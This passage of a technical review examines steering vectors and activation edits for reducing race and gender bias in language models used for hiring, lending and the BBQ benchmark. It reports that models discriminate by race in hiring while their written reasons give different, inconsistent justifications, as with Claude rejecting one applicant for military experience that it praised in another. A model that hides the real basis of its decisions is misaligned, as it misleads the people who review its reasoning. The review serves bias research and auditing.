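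Anderson and colleagues measured unfairness as the average change in predicted probability between the two versions of a record. They tested four vectors on both datasets, and unfairness fell in seven of the eight cases. Vectors from the simple race swap reduced it by 0.09 to 0.15, and in two cases accuracy fell significantly, by 4 to 6 percentage points. Vectors from the language model's counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02 to 0.09 and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In the eighth case, the COMPAS vector from the simple swap increased unfairness on COMPAS by 0.17.

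The vector probably did not work by removing race from the chosen layer. Disabling that layer reduced the original unfairness by only 1.6%, the largest reduction for any layer. Most of the improvement was in the direct effect of race, which bypasses the layer, while the indirect effect through the layer stayed about the same or rose slightly in several cases. The steering strength was also very large, at 75. TabPFN's activations have 192 numbers, so standard normalisation would give them a length of about √192 ≈ 14. Steering this strong could make the model less sensitive to its input in general, which would also shrink the gap between the two versions. Comparing the vector with a random one of the same length would help rule this out.

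### Does patching show where to edit?

Both of these studies assume that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that carries it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption for facts. The study used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then edited the weights at different layers to replace each fact with a false one. The tracing results barely predicted where edits would succeed. Their correlation with edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the usual place for such edits. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

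These percentages make tracing look worse than it is. The edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores also mean that an edit can work at almost any layer, including those where tracing finds nothing. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change at one layer can override information the model has built up over several others.

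*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) tests control vectors on another kind of error, in which a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus in a calculation. This is closer to steering a bias than changing a fact in the weights is. In five models and two types of problem, 70% to 100% of these errors formed in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a "minus" direction at the responsible layers changed between 4% and 93% of the wrong signs, while random directions of the same size changed 1 in 923. Phi-4's errors were the most concentrated in the late layers, yet it was the hardest model to steer. About 15 of its layers contributed to the sign, and its margin in favor of the wrong sign was typically very wide.

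Phi-4 was among the models that responded best to steering in the dialect study, so how well steering works depends on the behaviour as well as the model. In the sign experiment, the same vector reversed 95% of the *correct* minus signs in one type of problem in Llama-3.3-70B, because it represented "minus" rather than "mistake". A gender vector could similarly change gender wherever it appears, whether or not the model is using it unfairly.

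*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) helps explain why patching and steering can give different results. In a Qwen model and a Llama model, copying the activation for the desired answer at a single layer had almost no effect. Steering at the same layer had 54% and 82% of the effect of patching every layer, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural difference between the activations. When the researchers shrank the vectors to that size, the effect almost disappeared. A control vector can therefore work by overpowering the model's usual computation, even at a layer where patching has little effect.

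Some evidence suggests that Hase and colleagues' results for weights may not carry over to control vectors. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) used patching to choose layers in models that generate audio. Contrastive activation addition gave a better trade-off between changing the audio and preserving it when applied only to those layers instead of all of them, and listeners preferred the result by 47% to 15%. Restricting a weight-editing method to the same layers made it worse. However, the study compared steering the chosen layers with steering all layers, not with steering an equally small set of other layers.

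Patching is therefore a reasonable way to narrow down the layers to try before a direct search like Raj's, which is feasible for a model with a few dozen layers.

### Who can use these methods

Steering requires access to a model's internals. Anyone with suitable hardware can steer open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but a closed model can be steered only by the company that runs it.

All the language-model experiments in this section used open models in a research setting, and none involved a control vector in a commercial product. Companies may still use them, because a provider could steer its own model without announcing it, and its customers would see only the edited answers.

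## Tests on hiring and lending decisions

Newer models often favour Black or female applicants in hiring tests, the opposite of the bias people usually worry about. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, for about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, offered applicants with White names a phone interview 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The 13 newer models either had no significant gap or favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap in either race or gender.

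*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) traces the newer pattern to alignment training, the stage that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. This training made race, gender and disability count for more in hiring decisions, which helped women and Black candidates and hurt disabled ones. The direction of the bias still varies. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found that six small open models gave non-White candidates lower scores when job advertisements included phrases like "seamless cultural fit".

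A vector that always pushes decisions towards one group could therefore increase bias in another model or with another advertisement. Affine editing avoids this problem because it gives every applicant the same value along the race direction, whichever group the model favours.

### Realistic prompts bring the bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested affine editing on hiring decisions. They started with 120 real résumés from information technology and dropped nine very long ones for most tests. They made several copies of each résumé, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They then asked the model whether to interview each applicant.

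Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and the longest was a statement of several paragraphs about fairness. Another warned against discrimination in either direction. With a simple prompt, these instructions seemed to work, and the average race gap in four open models was below 2 points.

Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to nearly 12, and Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The models favoured Black applicants over White applicants and, usually by a smaller margin, women over men. Removing Meta's statements about diversity left the gaps about as large.

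Asking the commercial models to give brief reasons before answering mostly removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With one of the four instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of applicants with Black names and 6.3% of those with White names. The gap was only about 6 points, but White applicants were half as likely to get an interview. For this reason, American regulators compare selection rates as a ratio and, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, treat a rate below four-fifths of the comparison group's as evidence of adverse impact.

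Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed. Given the same résumé under two names, it accepted "Tamika Williams", saying her military experience was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", partly on the grounds that his experience was mostly military. Reading a model's explanations is therefore a poor way to check for this kind of bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes an automated search for such unmentioned factors in hiring, loan and admissions decisions.

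### The edit and its results

Karvonen and Marks did not build their race and gender directions from résumés. They used a synthetic dataset with 116 short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, in which names, pronouns or explicit statements indicate a person's race and gender. At each layer, the edit works as follows:

1. Compute the difference in means between the two groups, using every token.
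2. Divide each number in the difference by its standard deviation across activations, and scale the result to length one. Karvonen and Marks call this "whitening".
3. While the model reads a résumé, set the projection of every token's activation to the midpoint between the two groups.

They did this for race and gender together. Projection removal worked for two of the models in early trials, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

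Whitening reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models, whose activations are unusually large. It probably helps by keeping a few highly variable numbers from dominating the direction. But it can leave part of the difference between the groups in place. In the earlier example, the averages for women and men were (4, 3, 1) and (1, −1, 1), a difference of (3, 4, 0). If the standard deviations are 3, 1 and 1, whitening gives (1, 4, 0), or about (0.24, 0.97, 0) when scaled to length one. Editing along this direction reduces the distance between the averages from 5 to 1.9, while editing without whitening would reduce it to zero.

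The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap favours Black or female applicants. Gaps are in percentage points, and interview rates and MMLU scores are percentages.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | Interview rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 0.3 → −0.5 | 79.6 → 79.3 | 75.67 → 75.19 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.1 | 83.1 → 86.7 | 77.29 → 76.18 |
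| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 2.6 → 0.7 | 53.5 → 67.0 | 73.19 → 69.48 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 6.8 → 2.4 | 39.7 → 32.9 | 79.92 → 79.82 |

These results are impressive given that the directions came from a different kind of text. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. In a second test, which used General Motors' details and told the models to accept only the top 10%, race gaps fell from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to less than 0.6. However, the open models still accepted 42% to 79% of applicants before the edit, depending on the model and the instruction, so the test was much less selective than a 10% limit would be.

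The 2.5-point limit applies to averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With one instruction, the edit increased Gemma-3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it changed a 0.5-point gap in favour of women to a 3.2-point gap in favour of men. The average size of this model's gender gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. Some of this may be noise, since each rate comes from about 220 applications and 5.4 points is only 12 decisions. The improvement for race was much larger and more consistent.

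The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In Gemma-3 12B, interview rates rose from 48% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants to 67% for both. In Mistral, they fell from 34% and 46% to about 33% for both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but correcting a bias does not require both groups to end up above the higher original rate or below the lower one. An employer might need to adjust the prompt or acceptance threshold after the edit. With the simple prompt, where there was little bias to remove, interview rates changed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

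Another test removed the names and signalled race through a line about the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B and Mistral both favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured applicants from the predominantly White colleges by 2.1 and 1.0 points respectively. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but the models were probably responding to race, because a race direction built from other text removed most of the gap. This matters in practice because removing every clue to race from a résumé is harder than removing the name.

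The study covers only Black and White men and women. It doesn't cover age or disability, so an edited model could still penalise disabled candidates. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, whose wording can change a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks did not report comparing the edit with random directions or fine-tuning, and they tried it only on the open models.

### Why this edit transferred and an earlier one did not

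Nguyen and Tan's race subspace, learned from admissions decisions, failed when the prompt listed an applicant's qualifications as bullet points. Karvonen and Marks knew of this result and chose their synthetic dataset partly to see whether their own edit would transfer. The two edits differ in almost every respect:

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 2 and 3 billion | 12 to 27 billion |
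| Directions edited | 500 or 1,000 together | One for race and one for gender |
| Source of the directions | Training to reproduce decisions | Difference in average activations |
| Tokens edited | The last | All |
| Layers edited | One | All |

Larger models may represent race more consistently across prompts. Neither study tested this, but vectors also seem able to transfer in models with fewer than 12 billion parameters. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) report that single directions in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters generalised to several decision tasks unlike the texts from which the directions came. However, they measured how much the vectors changed decisions rather than using them to make decisions fairer.

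The number of directions and the way the researchers found them seem more important. Nguyen and Tan trained their 500-dimensional subspace to reproduce decisions, and a subspace that large can easily pick up features of the training prompts unrelated to race. Averaging isn't fitted to decisions, and anything the scenarios for both groups share cancels out. A 500-dimensional edit also replaces about a quarter of the activation in Gemma 2B, so it can do much more damage if it doesn't suit a new prompt.

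Some bias survived Nguyen and Tan's edit, possibly because later layers recovered race from the applicant's name. Editing every token makes that harder. Such recovery doesn't explain the failure on the bulleted list, where the edit reduced the differences between races but made the model reject nearly everyone. That looks like damage from the edit rather than bias it missed, which again suggests that the large learned subspace is the cause.

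The tests of transfer also differed in difficulty. Nguyen and Tan's bulleted prompt changed the layout and raised the university's stated acceptance rate from 1% to 20%. Their BiasScore counts every profile whose decision depends on the name, whereas Karvonen and Marks compared average interview rates. If changing the name helped ten Black applicants and hurt ten others, the average gap would be zero, but the BiasScore would still be positive.

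These explanations are untested. One could test them by applying the single-direction edit to Gemma 2B on the bulleted prompt, first at the last token of one layer and then everywhere. For now, the results are a reason to try a simple direction first, but they don't show which of its features makes it transfer.

### Equal approval rates and different activations

A model's activations can also differ by race when its decisions barely do. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary paper, studied this in mortgage lending, mainly with Gemma-3 12B. The test used 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same income, credit score, loan and location, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Its decisions differed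 within only 22 pairs, with only the White-named applicant approved in 12 and only the Black-named applicant approved in 10.

Tripathy and Buckmann then measured the average difference between the two groups' activations at the last token. The length of this difference vector grew from about 0 at the start of the network to about 1,200 just before the final layer, then dropped to about 8 at the final layer. They interpret this as the model amplifying information about race and then suppressing it.

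The growth is less striking because the activations also get larger. The difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where its length began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. The drop at the end might also be a result of how the activations were recorded. Models rescale the final activation before computing logits, and standard software records it after this step. If that happened here, the drop is little evidence of a mechanism for fairness.

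Tripathy and Buckmann next used the difference as a control vector on 100 pairs. Pushing the activations for approved White-named applicants towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals into denials at a strength of 40. Pushing the activations for denied Black-named applicants towards the White average changed far fewer denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5-14B, by contrast, steering changed the most decisions for applicants with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B gave no reliable result because steering made its output incoherent.

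The conclusion that the hidden bias is asymmetric rests on counting changed decisions, which is a crude measure. Suppose the logit for approval is 2 above the logit for denial in a typical approved application, and 6 below it in a typical denied one. A vector that can shift this gap by 3 in either direction would reverse the typical approval but not the typical denial, even though its effect on the logits is symmetric. Gemma denied nearly three-quarters of the applicants, and those with very low credit scores may have been far from approval. Comparing the shifts in the logits would show whether the bias itself is asymmetric.

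The placebo tests repeated the procedure with pairs of White names and pairs of Black names. The resulting vectors were much smaller and reversed far fewer approvals, so not just any difference between names is enough to produce the main result. But a smaller vector also changes the activations less at the same strength, so the tests don't show how much of the effect comes from the vector's size. Tripathy and Buckmann did not report a test with random vectors of the same length as the race vector. The race vector was about 1% as large as the activations, so a strength of 40 adds a change of about 40% of their size, which could alter decisions for reasons unrelated to race.

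The same problem affects another of their experiments. Steering in the late layers had little effect, so they took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. This reversed all 32 approvals at a strength of only 10. They see this as evidence that the late difference carries information the model could use in a decision. That may be right, but the vector from layer 46 was much longer, so a strength of 10 did not necessarily make a smaller change to the activations.

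The hiring results are better evidence that the model's representation of race matters. Karvonen and Marks tested the same Gemma-3 12B model without steering it and found almost no race gap with a simple prompt, but a 10-point gap after they added details about Meta. The mortgage prompts were also very simple, with only a name and five other facts, so equal approval rates on them are weak evidence of how the model would respond to a lender's real prompts.

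### Steering as an audit

An ordinary audit changes a name or a gender word in the prompt and checks whether the decision changes. Cyberey and colleagues change the concept inside the model instead. In their lending test, for example, they gave models the profiles of 1,000 German loan applicants with gender marked as unknown, and recorded the probability of the answer "Bad" for each applicant's credit risk. They then did the following:

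1. Move the activation to a neutral point along a gender vector.
2. Push it towards the masculine or feminine end in small steps, from −1 to 1. These limits come from the range that the model showed on a separate set of texts.
3. Fit a straight line to the predictions. Its slope is the model's sensitivity to gender.

A slope of −5 points means the predicted probability of bad credit falls by 5 points for each unit of steering in the feminine direction. If the decision should not depend on gender, the auditor sets a maximum acceptable slope in advance. The same test can check for relationships that should exist, such as an admissions model's response to steering along a direction for academic ability.

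The table compares steering with two ordinary tests. Negative numbers mean the model rated women as less risky than men. The "names" test used only the most strongly gendered names, and the two steering columns used vectors from different datasets.

| Model | Gender stated | Names | Steering, first vector | Steering, second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
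| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the best case for this method because a realistic prompt could also trigger the bias that steering suggested. Stating the applicant's gender revealed almost no bias, steering suggested a bias of about 5 points, and strongly gendered names then produced a gap nearly as large. But when Cyberey and colleagues added names that were slightly less strongly associated with one gender, the gap fell from 4.3 points to 1.3. This supports their point that ordinary audits depend heavily on the tester's choice of words, but it also makes the agreement with steering less convincing.

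Steering had little effect on how much the predictions depended on financial variables such as credit history. The share of variation in the predictions that came from each variable changed by at most 0.01 with steering, and by up to 0.07 when names were added. The vector therefore seems fairly specific to gender, at least in this task.

The results for race are harder to interpret. In one task, models decided whether to convict a defendant from a single statement, written in either African American or mainstream White American English. Steering towards "black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, by 2 to 20 points. But when the prompt explicitly called the defendant black or white, conviction rates were 6 to 15 points lower for black defendants. Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because their two race vectors always showed bias in the same direction in convictions.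 However, the size of the bias in Saul-7B, a legal model, was 19.7 points with one vector and 4.6 with the other.

Both effects could be real. As Sun and colleagues suggested about the words "black" and "white", safety training may take effect only when a model processes a prompt as being about race. A model could then give lenient judgments when the prompt states a defendant's race and harsher ones when only dialect indicates it. In that case, neither number alone would describe the model's bias, and an auditor would need to know what the court's prompts contain.

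### Is a bias that appears only under steering real?

A deployed model makes lending decisions from its prompt, without a race vector added to its activations. If no realistic prompt produces the steered behaviour, that behaviour harms no applicants. On this view, Tripathy and Buckmann found a way to manipulate Gemma rather than a bias in its lending decisions. They argue that the internal difference is still a risk because other interventions, including a small amount of fine-tuning, can make the model discriminate. That is a good reason to be careful about modifying a model, but it is a weaker claim than saying that the model discriminates now.

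The argument for taking steering seriously is that nobody can test every prompt. A few thousand applications with simple names will miss a bias that depends on a company's description or an unusual combination of clues, and steering may show that the model is capable of that bias. This argument is more convincing when the steering stays within the range that ordinary text produces, as Cyberey and colleagues intended, than when it is 40 times the natural difference between two groups.

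The vector also has to represent the right concept. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences in hiring rates by race or gender, but steering along directions for adaptability and collaboration changed how likely the models were to hire someone. That effect is not a concern in itself, since employers want both qualities. But if a race vector also partly represented adaptability, steering with it would change hiring decisions even in a model that ignored race.

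In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for unfair preferences hidden by a model's refusal to answer. They steer models away from refusing in order to expose these preferences. A refusal is real behaviour and may protect people while it lasts, but it is not evidence that the model would treat groups equally if it did answer.

The most useful response to a bias found by steering is to look for an ordinary prompt that produces it. For the mortgage model, one could add a bank's name, its lending policy and a fuller description of each applicant to the prompt, then compare approval rates again. A gap would show that the bias affects decisions without steering. If many varied prompts produced no gap, the steering result would justify retesting the model after any change, but not claiming that it treats applicants unfairly.

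## Results on stereotype benchmarks, and what unanswered questions hide

Hiring and lending prompts usually require a yes or no answer. BBQ, the question-answering test that FairSteer used, also accepts "unknown". A control vector can therefore improve a BBQ score either by changing which person the model names or by making it answer "unknown" instead.

### How BBQ scores an answer

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contains 325 question templates, each based on a documented stereotype. In one, a girl and a boy stay after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The ambiguous form gives no further information, so the right answer to "Who is bad at math?" is "unknown". The disambiguated form adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was scared of failing, so the right answer is the girl. Another version swaps the children, which makes the boy the right answer. Each version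 also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at math?", to distinguish a stereotype about girls and maths from a tendency to answer "the girl" to either question.

The scores depend on how far the model's answers lean towards the stereotype:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1

The lean is 1 if every named person fits the stereotype, 0 if the answers split evenly and −1 if they all go against it. The disambiguated score is the lean on disambiguated questions. The ambiguous score, which appears in FairSteer's results, is (1 − accuracy) × the lean on ambiguous questions. Parrish and colleagues include the error rate because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. A perfect model scores 0 on both because it never names anyone when the question is ambiguous, and half of the correct answers to disambiguated questions fit the stereotype.

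*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) explains that the ambiguous score is 0 both for a model that always answers "unknown" and for one that names each group equally often, although the second model gets every ambiguous question wrong. *KoBBQ* (2023), a Korean version of the test, recommends reading the bias score together with accuracy for a similar reason. Parrish and colleagues also caution that a score near zero does not prove a model is unbiased.

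### Eight vectors tuned on BBQ

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (*Shifting Perspectives*, 2025) built one control vector for each of eight kinds of bias in Mistral 7B Instruct. Each vector came from 300 pairs of prompts that contained the same BBQ question but ended in different answer letters, one of which stood for a less stereotyped answer. The vector was the first principal component of the differences in activations. For six of the eight biases, they began the prompts by telling the model to consider the relevant bias, because this gave better results on a validation set.

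They compared the vectors with three alternatives. The first was an instruction to give fair answers without stereotypes. The second, Self-Debias, has the model write several answers, asks it whether each contains social bias and keeps the first that passes. The third was fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions. The table shows the results averaged over the kinds of bias in each test, and higher is better throughout.

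| Test | No edit | Prompt | Self-Debias | Fine-tuning | Control vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, accuracy | 52.1 | 61.1 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 65.0 |
| CLEAR-Bias, non-stereotyped answers | 68.5 | 73.7 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
| StereoSet, combined score | 70.6 | 67.3 | – | 79.4 | 71.6 |
| MMLU, accuracy | 50.7 | 34.4 | 41.0 | 27.3 | 46.8 |

CLEAR-Bias asks its questions using known techniques for getting around a model's safety training. The StereoSet score combines fairness with the ability to recognise a sensible continuation, and an ideal model gets 100.

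Steering gained 12.8 percentage points on BBQ, 8.3 on CLEAR-Bias and 1 on StereoSet. It beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 comparisons: seven of eight on BBQ, five of six on CLEAR-Bias and none of three on StereoSet. According to the paper's abstract, steering beat prompting and Self-Debias in every case, but there was one exception. On BBQ's religion questions, steering reached 58.0%, compared with 65.7% for the prompt and 62.0% for Self-Debias. The religion vector also lowered the unedited model's StereoSet score for religion from 87.6 to 83.5.

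The vectors lowered the model's MMLU score by 3.9 points, much less than the alternatives did, though part of this advantage may come from how weak the alternatives were. Fine-tuning left the model barely above the 25% it would get by guessing, which Siddique and colleagues attribute to overfitting. They describe only one set of fine-tuning settings, but used validation questions to choose the vectors' layers, strengths and prompt wording. Surprisingly, one sentence about fairness lowered the score on this general knowledge test by 16 points, which suggests that the model, from 2023, was easy to disrupt.

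The validation questions also came from BBQ, and the gains shrink as the tests become less similar to BBQ. CLEAR-Bias includes multiple-choice questions about two people, much like BBQ's. StereoSet compares the probabilities of whole sentences, so a preference for certain answer letters or for "unknown" does not help there. Fine-tuning on the same BBQ questions still gained almost 9 points on StereoSet, so training on BBQ does not in itself prevent transfer. The vectors may capture something closer to BBQ's answer format.

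Siddique and colleagues report a single BBQ accuracy figure that combines ambiguous and disambiguated questions. Suppose a model gets 30% of the ambiguous questions and 74% of the others right, for an average of 52%. If an edit changes these figures to 70% and 60%, the average rises to 65%. That is about the gain they found, but the model now does worse on questions that have an answer. Their one worked example fits this possibility. The question is which of two men was driving when the police stopped a car, and steering changed the model's answer from David Li to "Can't answer".

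That was the right change for that question. But declining to answer can't explain the entire result. Half of BBQ's questions are ambiguous, so a model that always answered "unknown" would score about 50%, while the steered model scored between 58% and 69% on every kind of bias.

### The answer rate inside the score

On an ambiguous question, every answer that names a person is wrong. The error rate is therefore the same as the answer rate, the share of questions on which the model names someone:

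ambiguous score = answer rate × lean

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind FairSteer, used this in *Beyond Bias Scores* to examine what a control vector changes. Their vector was the average activation after a stereotyped answer minus the average after an anti-stereotyped one. In the main test, they applied it at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B on 28,824 BBQ questions in 11 categories.

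On the religion questions, for example, the ambiguous score barely changed, from 0.075 to 0.072, but the answer rate fell from 0.845 to 0.485. The lean among the answers therefore rose from 0.075/0.845 ≈ 0.09 to 0.072/0.485 ≈ 0.15. Out of every 100 questions, stereotyped answers fell from about 46 to 28 and anti-stereotyped ones from about 38 to 21. Readers would see fewer unsupported claims about religious groups, which is an improvement, but a slightly larger share of those claims would follow the stereotype.

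The lean can also change even if the model's choices between people stay the same. Suppose a model has a lean of 0.2 on half of the questions and 0 on the other half, so its overall lean is 0.1. If it stops answering the second half, its overall lean rises to 0.2. Li and colleagues checked for this effect in a case where the disambiguated score had risen from 0.029 to 0.115. Giving each question template its original weight reduced the new score to 0.068, so a little over half of the apparent deterioration came from a change in the mix of questions answered.

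The ambiguous score fell in all 11 categories, by 0.143 on average, and the published figures imply that the lean fell in every category except religion. For questions about socioeconomic status, the score fell from 0.373 to 0.020 while the answer rate fell from 0.892 to 0.542. If the lean had not changed, the lower answer rate would have reduced the score only to 0.227. By the same calculation across all categories, about 30% of the average fall came from the lower answer rate, and the rest from a smaller lean among the questions the model still answered.

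This setting was also deliberately hard. Li and colleagues separated the two effects in 99 combinations of model, category, layer and strength. The lower answer rate accounted for a median of 4% of the change in stereotyped answers. It accounted for more than half of the change in 17% of the combinations, and for more than the entire change in 11%. The confound is therefore uncommon but sometimes decisive, and a bias score alone doesn't show when it is.

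The disambiguated score, which excludes "unknown" answers, improved much less. It fell in 8 of the 11 categories, by 0.020 on average, and rose for age and religion. Counting every fall as an improvement overstates the progress, because a negative score indicates bias in the opposite direction. For questions that combine race and socioeconomic status, for example, the score went from −0.005 to −0.072. Scores moved closer to zero in only four categories and further away in six. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which tests the side effects of steering, avoids this problem by using the absolute value of both BBQ scores.

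### Declining to answer when the answer is there

Li and colleagues also counted how often steering changed an answer to "unknown", using 1,500 ambiguous and 1,500 disambiguated questions from six categories. Steering did this for 23.1% of the ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is right, and for 20.8% of the disambiguated ones, where it is wrong. These rates are close, so the vector had not made the model better at recognising when information was missing.

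Nearly all of the wrong changes came from two categories. The rate was 83.2% for religion and 32.8% for gender identity, but between 0.4% and 4.4% for the other four. Accuracy on the disambiguated religion questions was 8.4% after steering, compared with 48.4% for the unedited model across the six categories. The religion figures vary a lot between experiments. In this sample, steering changed the answer to "unknown" on 79.6% of the ambiguous religion questions, but in the full set the answer rate fell by only 36 points. In a third experiment, on templates not used to build the vector, the share of "unknown" answers about religion rose by 1.5 points.

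The strength of the edit is a likely reason for such large effects. Li and colleagues call it projection removal, but their formula is

new activation = h − α(h · u)u

with α = 8 in the main test. Ordinary projection removal has α = 1. With α = 8, a projection of 7 becomes −49, so the edit reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11.6 to 57.4 and cut accuracy on 400 MMLU questions from 54.5% to 31.8%. A random direction at the same strength changed almost nothing, but that is a weak control. Activations usually have only a small component along a random direction, so multiplying it by −7 makes little difference.

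Some of the "unknown" answers look more like damage than caution. Li and colleagues scored each option by its average log-probability per token and counted the highest as the model's choice, rather than letting the model write an answer. In one question about someone's memory, "Can't be determined" became less likely after steering, falling from −4.84 to −5.15, but it had the highest score because "My son" and "My grandma" fell further. In another, about which of two friends is a religious extremist, "Not known" rose from −18.23 to −6.88. That was the highest score of the three options, but it is still a probability of only about 0.1% per token. Before steering, "The Muslim friend" had a score of −0.85, or about 43% per token.

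The size of the effect also depends on a scoring choice that has nothing to do with bias. On one sample of 600 questions, steering raised the share of "unknown" answers by 20 points when Li and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities, but by 2 points when they added them up. They found that the effect survived this change in five of six categories elsewhere.

Llama-3.2-3B showed the reverse pattern. Its ambiguous score did not move in any of the six categories tested, and its answer rate hardly changed in five of them, while its disambiguated score fell in all six. Li and colleagues treat this as a genuine change in preference, and as evidence that their own thesis does not hold as a general rule. But the model ended up favouring anti-stereotyped answers in every category. Its disambiguated scores started between −0.09 and 0.13 and ended between −0.38 and −0.04, further from zero than before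 in five of the six categories.

### A prompt compared with a vector

Li and colleagues compared several interventions in Qwen2.5-7B on BBQ's age questions. The table gives percentages, with answer rates calculated from the other two columns.

| Intervention | Answer rate | Stereotyped share of answers | Stereotyped answers out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Vector, added | 98.8 | 48.9 | 48.3 |
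| Vector, projection removal with α = 8 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 43.0 |
| One-line prompt | 85.9 | 46.1 | 39.6 |
| Prompt and projection removal | 55.3 | 55.3 | 30.6 |

The last row has by far the fewest stereotyped answers, but only because the model answered little more than half of the questions. Among the answers it gave, the stereotyped share was higher than with no intervention.

The one-line prompt reduced that share the most and needed no access to the model's internals, but it also lowered the answer rate. Adding the vector reduced the share by less and did not change the answer rate, so using a vector from contrast pairs need not lead to fewer answers. Neither reduction is clearly a benefit, because the unedited share was already close to an even split. The prompt moved it from 1.5 points above 50% to 3.9 points below.

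These shares warrant some caution because the same model's ambiguous score for age, 0.344, implies that about 68% of its answers to ambiguous questions were stereotyped, not 51.5%. The two analyses evidently used different questions or counted stereotyped answers differently.

### A direction built from gradients

Li and colleagues then tried to design a direction that changes the model's preference without changing how often it answers. Their method, gradient-constrained direction design, starts from the gradient of each answer's score and works as follows:

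1. Compute the gradients for the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and "unknown" options, and average each over half of the question templates.
2. Subtract the stereotyped gradient from the anti-stereotyped one. The result is the direction that most quickly changes the balance between them.
3. Remove this direction's projection onto the "unknown" gradient, and scale what is left to length one.

As an example with two-number vectors, suppose step 2 gives (2, 1) and the "unknown" gradient is (0, 1). Step 3 leaves (2, 0) before scaling. A small move in this direction changes the balance between the two people but does not change the score for "unknown". For a larger move, this holds only approximately.

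Li and colleagues applied this gradient-based direction with the same formula and strength as the original vector, and tested both on the other half of the templates. The original vector raised the share of "unknown" answers by 7.1 points, while the gradient-based direction lowered it by 0.5. Accuracy on disambiguated questions was 48.3% without an edit, 45.8% with the original vector and 49.3% with the gradient-based direction. The gradient-based direction also did far less general damage, raising perplexity from 11.6 to 12.8, compared with 101.3 for the original vector in this experiment. With the gradient-based direction, only 1.6 points of the fall in stereotyped answers came from preference, compared with 0.4 points with the original vector.

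Li and colleagues also ran an ablation, repeating the experiment with one ingredient removed or replaced. Removing the projection onto the stereotyped or anti-stereotyped gradient in step 3 worked as well as using the "unknown" gradient. Skipping the step gave the same answer rate and only a slightly smaller change in preference. The constraint that gives the method its name is therefore not what made it work, as they acknowledge. They credit the use of gradients rather than average activations.

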